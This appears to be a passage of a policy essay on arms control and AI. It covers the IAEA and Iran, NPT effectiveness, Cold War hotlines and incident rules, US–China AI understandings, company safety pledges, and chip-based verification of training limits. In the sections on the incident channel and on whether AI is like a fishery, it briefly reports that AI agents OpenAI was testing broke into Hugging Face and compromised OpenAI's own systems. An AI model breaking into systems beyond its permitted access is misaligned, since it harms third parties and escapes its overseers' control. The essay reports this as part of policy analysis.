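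Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power station but none of the other sites, and in September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). In November the IAEA said it still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg. The agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month, but it had been unable to check this stock for 17 months. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

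None of this shows that Iran is building a bomb. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that IAEA director Rafael Grossi said in October he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair the damaged plants. Iran says it will not let inspectors into the plants until the war ends for good and its other conditions are met.

Iran's refusal partly reflects the transparency–security trade-off. In 2021 Iran investigated whether saboteurs had used IAEA cameras to help attack a centrifuge workshop. The agency firmly denied that they had. In November 2026 the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that the offer could tempt inspectors to spy, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Whether or not inspectors ever helped an attacker, sites that Iran opened to them have since been bombed.

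Some governments may conclude that Iran was attacked because it stopped short of building a bomb, and that North Korea was left alone because it built one. The comparison is imperfect, since North Korea could also threaten Seoul with ordinary artillery and Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what its power station needed. But the attacks have made it harder to argue that letting inspectors in makes a country safer.

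### Treaty, allies or threats?

Three of the four UN members that never joined the NPT have nuclear weapons, compared with only one, North Korea, of the roughly 186 countries that joined as non-nuclear states. This is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it seems, because India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. The same selection problem arose with the IMF's Article VIII.

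CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies of the treaty, with varied results. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found in 2007 that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not reduced proliferation worldwide. In 2016 Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the fact that countries willing to forgo the bomb are more likely to join, and still found that ratifying made a country less likely to seek it. Only about ten countries have ever built a bomb, so a few disputed cases can change such results.

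Alliances also seem to affect whether countries seek nuclear weapons. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found in 2004 that countries were more likely to seek them if they faced a military threat and less likely if a great power protected them. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards a bomb after signing the NPT, and both stopped under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. NPT membership alone had not stopped them, although it allowed the United States to cite a promise they had made.

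After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main suppliers of nuclear technology began to coordinate their export controls. The controls slowed some programmes, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Matthew Kroenig found in 2009 that countries that received the most sensitive nuclear help were more likely to get the bomb, which suggests that controls are worthwhile where suppliers keep to them.

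Military force has a mixed record. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put far more people and money into the secret programme that inspectors missed.

The treaty probably did most to restrain countries that were only mildly interested in the bomb, by reassuring them about their neighbours and making a secret programme riskier. For more determined countries, its effect depended on whether a powerful government would act on what inspectors found.

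### The promise to disarm

In May 2026 the NPT's five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed statement, the third in a row to fail. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Iran refused, and objected that a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities had disappeared from the draft. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews.

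Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers did cooperate to strip the draft of specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons, leaving a call for "constructive dialogue". Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained that countries without nuclear weapons had shown flexibility and that the nuclear powers should have shown more.

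The complaint is partly justified. The world has far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, but Article VI sets no deadline, and the nuclear powers have not kept some of the promises they made under it. At the 2000 conference, for example, they agreed to preserve the ABM Treaty, which the United States left two years later.

No country has left the NPT over the nuclear powers' failure to disarm, and North Korea and Iran had more pressing reasons for their programmes. But the failure has made it harder to expand inspections. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament, and it still hasn't accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

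## What do hotlines, incident rules and voluntary pledges achieve?

Governments that can't agree to limit a weapon have often agreed to talk about it instead. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or advance notice, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes such measures as voluntary and non-binding. They address a different danger from the prisoner's dilemma: two countries that both want to avoid a war may still fight one if either mistakes an accident for an attack.

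A hotline helps most when the receiver can check some of what it hears, because the sender is then less likely to lie. Suppose a government sees an explosion and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival caused it on purpose. It will retaliate if the chance is above 15 percent. The rival says over the hotline that the explosion was an accident. If an innocent rival would always say this and a guilty one would say it half the time, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11 percent, and the government holds back. If a guilty rival would always say it too, the chance stays at 20 percent and the government retaliates.

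### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. Khrushchev announced his final decision to remove the missiles over Moscow radio, partly to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link for use "in time of emergency", and it opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because leaders can misunderstand each other's speech and translators need time.

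The hotline's first serious test was the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967, when Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier to help and told Kosygin where they were going and why. Soviet ships nearby could see that this was true.

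Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action if Israel kept advancing into Syria. Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast, and a ceasefire took hold that day. The hotline made it quicker to send threats as well as reassurance, and nobody can show that the two countries would have fought without it. In December 1979 President Carter used the hotline to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet troops had just killed Afghanistan's leader, but Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, replied that the Afghan government had invited them.

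### Rules for warships

American and Soviet warships followed each other constantly in the 1960s, and their crews took deliberate risks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier.

The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement themselves and signed it in May 1972. It did not restrict how many ships either side could have or where they could sail. Its main rules covered conduct:

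- ships shadowing the other side must keep far enough away to avoid a collision
- crews must not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges
- ships must not hamper carriers that are launching or landing aircraft
- each side must give three to five days' notice of exercises that endanger ships or aircraft

Officers also met every year to review complaints, usually with films and logs from the ships involved. By rough American counts, dangerous encounters fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in 1982–83, although the Soviet navy had grown and was at sea more often. In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded the Mediterranean. Soviet crews practised attacks on American carriers, which at least stretched the rules, but no ships fired or collided.

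This is good evidence of an effect, because the agreement covered behaviour that the navies could count before and after. The agreement was also easy to keep. Neither navy wanted to lose ships to a reckless manoeuvre, and neither needed inspectors, because a captain knows at once when someone aims a gun at his ship. The rules did less when a collision served a political purpose. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships near Crimea, because the Soviet Union denied that the warships had any right to be there.

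### The testing pause of 1958–61

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. On 22 August the United States and Britain offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were to open in Geneva. Both carried out more tests before that date, and the Soviet Union tested twice more in early November. None of the three then tested for almost 34 months, apart from secret American experiments at Los Alamos that released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive.

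The United States and the Soviet Union paused nuclear testing in the late 1950s without signing an agreement. Each government announced its own intentions and could change them. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, and Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not resume unless the West did.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
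|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 | 5 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 | 2 | 1 |

On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it set off the first bomb two days later. One of the tests that followed, at about 50 megatons, was the largest man-made explosion ever. Soviet engineers must have been preparing for months while their diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. The United States had prepared much less and managed only small underground tests that autumn.

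The pause kept a lot of fallout out of the air in 1959 and 1960, but the countries rushed to test before it and tested heavily afterwards. The years in the table average about 74 tests, compared with 55 in 1957, so the pause may have moved tests to other years more than it prevented them. In March 1962 President Kennedy said the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspections. Fifteen months later he promised not to be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere, and that summer's treaty made the promise binding. American sensors could detect such tests from abroad, so a second informal pause was less risky than it sounded.

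### Calls that China did not answer

American and Chinese forces have had similar channels and rules, with poorer results. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan island, and for about twelve hours Chinese officials did not return the American ambassador's calls. China suspended the military hotline in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. China agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023, but the two sides have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

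The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. But the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Such intercepts became much rarer after the two presidents met in November 2023, which suggests that orders from national leaders mattered more than the rules.

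China has less reason to want safe encounters than the Soviet navy had. It objects to American surveillance flights near its coast, and rules that make the flights safer also make them easier to continue. Cutting a hotline is also an easy way to protest, because it does no harm until a crisis comes. The Chinese and American defence ministries held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2–3 November 2026. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

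### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

The two governments have reached three main understandings about AI.

| Understanding | What triggers it | Who must report | What the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (November 2024) | A decision to use nuclear weapons | Nobody | Nothing |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | An AI "incident", so far undefined | Not settled | Damage to its own systems |
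| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | A "major" military action, so far undefined | Nobody | Nothing |

In their nuclear statement in Lima, quoted by Lonergan, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Like "no gas", the statement sets a simple limit, and neither government seems to have wanted to cross it. It doesn't restrict using AI to detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, even though a president with ten minutes to decide may do little more than accept the recommendation.

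On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The two sides discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up the incident channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes it in one sentence, as a communication channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

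The 1963 hotline agreement set no threshold for using the line, and leaders decided for themselves when to do so, although the Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) argues that without a threshold "nobody knows when to pick up". A duty to report accidents does need a threshold, because junior officials have to decide whether an event counts. A better model for that duty is a US–Soviet agreement of 1971, which required each side to notify the other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In interviews with VOA, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, proposed that the trigger for AI could be an autonomous agent breaking into computers in either country, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested serious harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital.

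Triolo also notes that neither government can report what its companies haven't told it, so each first needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report. Even with such a rule, reports may come too late. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the American government probably could not have told Beijing anything for a week.

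China would then have had to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered such an attack would have good reason to blame a runaway agent. Kosygin could check Johnson's story by watching the aircraft. Chinese officials would have needed logs and perhaps details of the model to check this one, and OpenAI and the American government would have wanted to keep those secret. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

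The November understanding is the vaguest of the three. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. In the same interview, he said AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. A drone that picks its own target in a battle would violate the first version but perhaps not the second, if a person had ordered the operation.

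No written statement from the talks includes Trump and Xi's agreement on human control of military AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

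Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported on the day of the meeting that officials had also not yet settled the details of the incident channel.

### Pledges by companies

The White House has obtained more specific promises from American companies than from China. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan for outside audits and "robust internal controls". Trump called the plan "morally binding", and it leaves the companies to regulate themselves, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

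The White House announced on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the January deadline.

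Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor, but they may not learn how thorough the audit was. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, so that careless ones can't undercut those who do the work properly. Such rules would benefit established audit firms, but the concern is reasonable when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

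A company can also change a pledge when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that promise, and under the new policy it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). The old pledge committed Anthropic to hold back even if its competitors did not, which brings the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

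The new condition is easier to accept but may rarely be met. A company with a six-month lead can pause for six months at most, and the pause uses up the lead. Companies that are behind never pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies similar reasoning to countries, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If every lead seems too small, a company that promised to pause once ahead would never have to do so.

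### A declaration without the main powers

In September 2026, around the UN General Assembly, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They want mandatory testing with outside review, and they want governments to report serious incidents to each other. They also want the UN to consider a body, loosely modelled on the IAEA, that could set standards and verify compliance.

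The declaration's signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign, according to The Tribune. By Crootof's standard for weapons bans, the declaration's most serious failure is the absence of the two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China. It could still matter if the signatories made companies report incidents as a condition of selling in their markets, much as Japan's buying power helped to enforce the bluefin rules.

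### First steps or substitutes?

Supporters of talks argue that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA. Former American officials argue that dialogue gives Washington useful insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

The Cold War dates fit the view that small agreements help lead to larger ones. The hotline opened in the same month that the superpowers signed the test ban, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement a day before the first limits on missiles. But better relations could have produced both the small agreements and the large ones. A stronger argument is that an AI incident channel would force each government to learn what its own AI companies are doing, which it would need to know to enforce any limit.

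Critics think the talks replace results. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), the Taiwanese scholar Kuo Yu-jen says China's aim was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, so he was hardly using the talks to prepare for a treaty. But the talks did not stop him from pressuring China, since a new American restriction on chip exports took effect the day he met Xi.

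A measure can only substitute for a limit that governments might otherwise have adopted. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. If he is right, the incident channel has not displaced a stricter limit. The criticism that weak measures take the place of limits applies better to the White House accord. Congress could regulate American companies without China's agreement, and promises that appear to deal with the problem give Congress a reason to wait.

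## In what ways is AI like these cases, and in what ways is it not?

The same properties that made earlier agreements easier or harder would affect a government that tried to limit AI rather than only discuss it or collect pledges.

| Property | Where it helped | Where it hurt |
|---|---|---|
| How many parties must agree | Missiles: two | Mackerel: seven |
| Whether others can see the activity | Battleships and silos | Germ weapons |
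| Whether harmful uses can be separated from valuable ones | CFCs, once substitutes existed | Chlorine, which waterworks need |
| What a secret breach would gain | Little, from a few hidden missiles among thousands | A lot, from a few hidden warheads when the other side has none |
| How fast the technology changes | Fur sealing | Warships, as carriers overtook battleships |
| Whether one side expects to stay ahead | Missiles in 1972, when neither did | The bomb in 1946, when American officials expected years alone |

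### Few leaders, close followers

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Nearly all of them are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments could cover them. The research firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. OpenAI, Google and Meta came in between.

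It might not cover them for long. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

Estimates of the lag vary. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models, recently three to six months behind, may fall up to nine months behind. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported in November that the gap between open and closed models was narrowing, citing Kimi's win over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from different years on a single set of tests, because each test suits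 the models of its time, and one that every model now passes can't show a gap. Still, all these estimates are under a year, whereas the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years.

If only the leading labs stopped, others might catch up within months, but they might not pull ahead as quickly. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese labs advance partly through distillation, training a model on the output of a better one. Several of those labs deny it. If they do rely on distillation, they would have no better model to copy once they caught up.

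A short lead should make each side less confident of winning a race, which ought to help negotiators, but it also leaves the leader little time for caution. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Ord concluded that an AI project's rivals would stay close behind even with wartime secrecy, so its builders should not put off safety work until the end.

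### Chips and copies

Chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a leading model, and few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the best ones and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Lamberth and Scharre explain that it could also restrict chips made in other countries because the factories there used American equipment.

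The controls seem to have some effect. The United States recently tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models as a result. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to do without American technology, and DeepSeek is moving to chips made by Huawei.

Uranium is easier than chips to limit by treaty because the amount a bomb requires changes slowly, whereas better methods keep reducing the computation that a given AI capability requires. Lamberth and Scharre report that for one standard test of image recognition, the requirement halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a task that needs 100,000 chips today would need 6,250 in three years. The requirement may not fall at the same rate for today's models, but if it did, a treaty would have to keep lowering its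 limit to block the same capability. Eventually the limit would cover computers that ordinary businesses own.

Unlike uranium, a trained model can be copied, because it is a file. Running it also takes far less computing power than training it did. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model in 2023, but the model leaked onto an internet forum. Controls on chips therefore work best before a model has been trained.

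### What a hidden breach would gain

If rivals can match any advance within months, a government gains little by cheating. But some researchers expect AI systems to take over much of the work of improving AI. A small lead might then grow until nobody could catch up.

The repeated game can include this possibility. Keeping the agreement still pays 3 a round, and cheating still pays 5 at once and 1 in each later round. Now suppose that cheating also has a probability q of winning a permanent advantage, worth 5 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

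δ ≥ 0.5/(1 − q)

With no chance of a permanent advantage, δ must be at least 0.5, as before. With a 25 percent chance, it must be at least 0.67. At 50 percent it would have to be 1, so even a very patient government would cheat. Nobody knows the value of q for AI, and a treaty could fail merely because one government believed q was high.

### Telling military from civilian use

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet governments have limited some weapons and not others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference by two features of a technology. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how it is made, where it is deployed and how fast it could be converted from one use to the other. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and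 the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated.

A treaty needs closer inspection when a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones. If the technology is widely used across the military and the economy, the trade-off between transparency and security gets worse, because an inspector looking for armed drones in a factory also sees parts and methods that go into many other weapons and products.

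| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement possible if inspectors see little (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear fuel) | "Dead zone" (cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, which made 29 cases because some changed category over time. Five cases were in the dead zone, and governments reached an agreement on only one of them, biological weapons. That agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no inspectors.

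Their best evidence comes from the late 1970s, when the same two governments negotiated over missiles and over weapons against satellites. By then military missiles sat in silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites, so the two were easy to tell apart. It was harder to tell whether a spacecraft was a weapon. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. American officials refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The two countries signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979. The satellite talks had stalled well before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, so the invasion can't be the reason.

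Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and predict that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, so inspectors would have to see how it works. What they learned could expose other forces and commercial products that use similar code. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate what others do with such technology instead of who has it. They admit that governments could then respond only after the damage was done, which would be of little use against an irreversible accident.

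This prediction takes the theory beyond its evidence. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, partly because including them would have made the theory look too successful. They describe AI as much the same kind of enabling technology, so none of their 29 cases is quite like it. A technology can also change category. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, but a few years later it mostly used separate ones. Governments might likewise keep military AI in separate data centres if they wanted others to be able to tell it apart from civilian AI.

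A limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model would avoid the problem, because inspectors would not need to know what the model was for. The American experts had a similar idea in March 1946, when they proposed that only an international authority should run dangerous atomic plants. Such a limit would do much more harm in AI than in atomic energy, because it would also hold back medical research and every other good use of large models. Governments refused to give up motor vehicles in order to limit tanks, and they may not accept this limit either.

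### Limits on particular uses

CNAS also thinks a ban on all military AI is unlikely to work, but sees room for narrower rules. Lamberth and Scharre compare "no AI" to a promise by nineteenth-century governments not to industrialise. Governments met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss limits on particular products of industry, such as exploding bullets, gas and submarines, but they never tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Submarines were easy to define, but several of the rules still failed because of how submarines and bombers worked in war.

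A present-day rule could follow the same pattern. Governments worried about swarms might ban all small armed drones, however simple their software, because an inspector can see a drone's size and weapons but can't easily tell whether it picks its own targets. Or they could agree on how uncrewed warships must behave near other vessels, as the American and Soviet navies did for ships with crews. Rules on AI in nuclear command would be harder to check, because an adversary can't observe what goes on there.

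These proposals suit weapons better than general-purpose models. A model that a company trains to write software may also be able to break into computers, and no rule about drones would affect it. Lamberth and Scharre suggest controlling such models through limits on chips. They argue that these limits would be useful even if some chips got through, because a violator would need so many.

### A fishery or an arms race?

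Suppose five developers can each release a new system quickly or take time to test it. A quick release earns its developer 100 but adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident in which each of the five would lose 4,000. This raises the developer's own expected loss by 40 and the other four's by a combined 160. Since the developer gains 100 and bears only 40 of the risk, it releases quickly. If all five do so, each earns 100 but has an expected loss of 200, so all are worse off than if they had waited. The incentives are the same as in Hardin's pasture, but the shared resource being used up is safety instead of grass.

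A developer that thought a quick release added three percentage points to the risk would put its own loss at 120 and would wait, whatever the others did. It would need no treaty, like the rich countries that had reason to cut CFCs even if no one else did. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change behaviour without a treaty, though evidence that the danger was small would encourage developers to hurry.

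Unlike most weapons, an AI system that escaped control could harm its builder first. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, as a Fudan University scholar points out in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He argues that such risks don't depend on which country's company built the model. But harm at home does not always make a government stop, and the Soviet Union continued its germ weapons programme after anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk and killed Soviet citizens.

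AI resembles arms to the extent that governments care about who is ahead. In the example, a government that cared only about the gap between itself and a rival would release quickly however great the danger, because it would keep the 100 for itself, while an accident would hurt both equally. No real government is that extreme, but McNamara (2024) notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that leaders often expect countries that fall behind in AI to lose their standing as great powers.

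The two comparisons point to different treaties. If the main problem is shared risk, an agreement should cover as many developers as possible and set a common standard of caution. It could still work if some developers cheated, since each careless release adds only part of the danger. Developers would also gain by sharing their safety methods. If the main problem is advantage, the agreement needs fewer parties, limits that leave neither side behind, and good monitoring before anyone gives up much. Sharing safety methods could then backfire. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investment in safety can increase the risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

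A quota on computing power would need a total low enough for safety and shares that rivals could accept. Shares based on existing data centres would favour the United States. Governments that expected such a rule would have a reason to build more data centres before the talks, just as mackerel fleets strengthened their claims by overfishing. A Fudan scholar warns that "arms control" could write existing gaps between countries into international rules. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan for much the same reason.

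### Are the comparisons sound?

Some critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison listed in 2023. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital, while nuclear weapons need large physical plants. AI also advances so fast that it may change during negotiations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by comparison, took effect about 25 years after the first bombs. According to Hatz, other critics add that nothing has yet alarmed governments about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Scharre himself discusses the limits of arms-race and deterrence analogies in Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024).

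The point about private companies is weaker outside the nuclear cases, because treaties have changed how private companies build tankers and make refrigerants. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit private chemical plants, although Vaynman and Volpe note that the industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. The speed of AI development is a more serious difficulty. The ozone treaty's members can tighten its schedule without a new treaty, but they had years between decisions, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

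On software, Baker (2023) replies in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors could concentrate on chips, which are physical. He also gives a good reason to study nuclear treaties in particular, which is that more than a dozen of them have required verification, over more than fifty years. He counts only two other major arms treaties since the Second World War that did. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI researchers already know the ideas of nuclear deterrence. This familiarity makes the comparison easy to explain, but it also means the comparison can mislead more people.

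Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence and examples of failed plans to avoid, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study the history, but they give little support for expecting an AI treaty to work because a nuclear one did. Hatz also acknowledges that historians can't rerun events to see what would have happened otherwise.

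Critics can also object that the treaties people study are a selected sample, because agreements that lasted are better known than those that collapsed or that nobody managed to negotiate. Suppose 10 of 12 surviving treaties had inspectors, and so did 40 of 48 failed ones. The proportions are the same, so these figures would be no evidence that inspectors help treaties last, but someone who looked only at the survivors might think they were.

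Some researchers have tried to correct for this. Scharre's table of 44 attempts at arms control includes many failures, and Vaynman and Volpe looked at negotiations that broke down as well as those that succeeded. Neither study could include agreements that governments never thought worth attempting, so their samples probably still make agreement look easier than it is. Comparisons within a single treaty avoid part of the problem. The tanker owners Mitchell studied faced discharge limits and equipment rules at the same time, so the treaty's survival can't explain why they obeyed one and broke the other.

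## Could limits on AI be verified and enforced?

Even governments that wanted a limit on AI would want proof that the other side was keeping it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines this problem through a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China promise to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing, and to let a joint body monitor it. Both could still build whatever they liked. The agreement would only give each country warning of what the other was doing, so it would be weaker than a cap but easier to accept.

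Under this agreement, AI companies and the owners of large data centres would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. The joint body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the two didn't match.

### How many chips a large run needs

Developers measure the size of a training run in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and training typically achieves about 40 percent of that. One chip therefore does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and

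chips needed = size of run ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹ × days)

For a run that lasts 90 days:

| Size of run (operations) | H100 chips | Price of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | $100,000 | 5 kW |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | $10 million | 450 kW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | $1 billion | 45 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | $10 billion | 450 MW |

The prices assume $500,000 for 16 chips, the estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. Newer chips each do more work, so proposals often count chips in "H100-equivalents".

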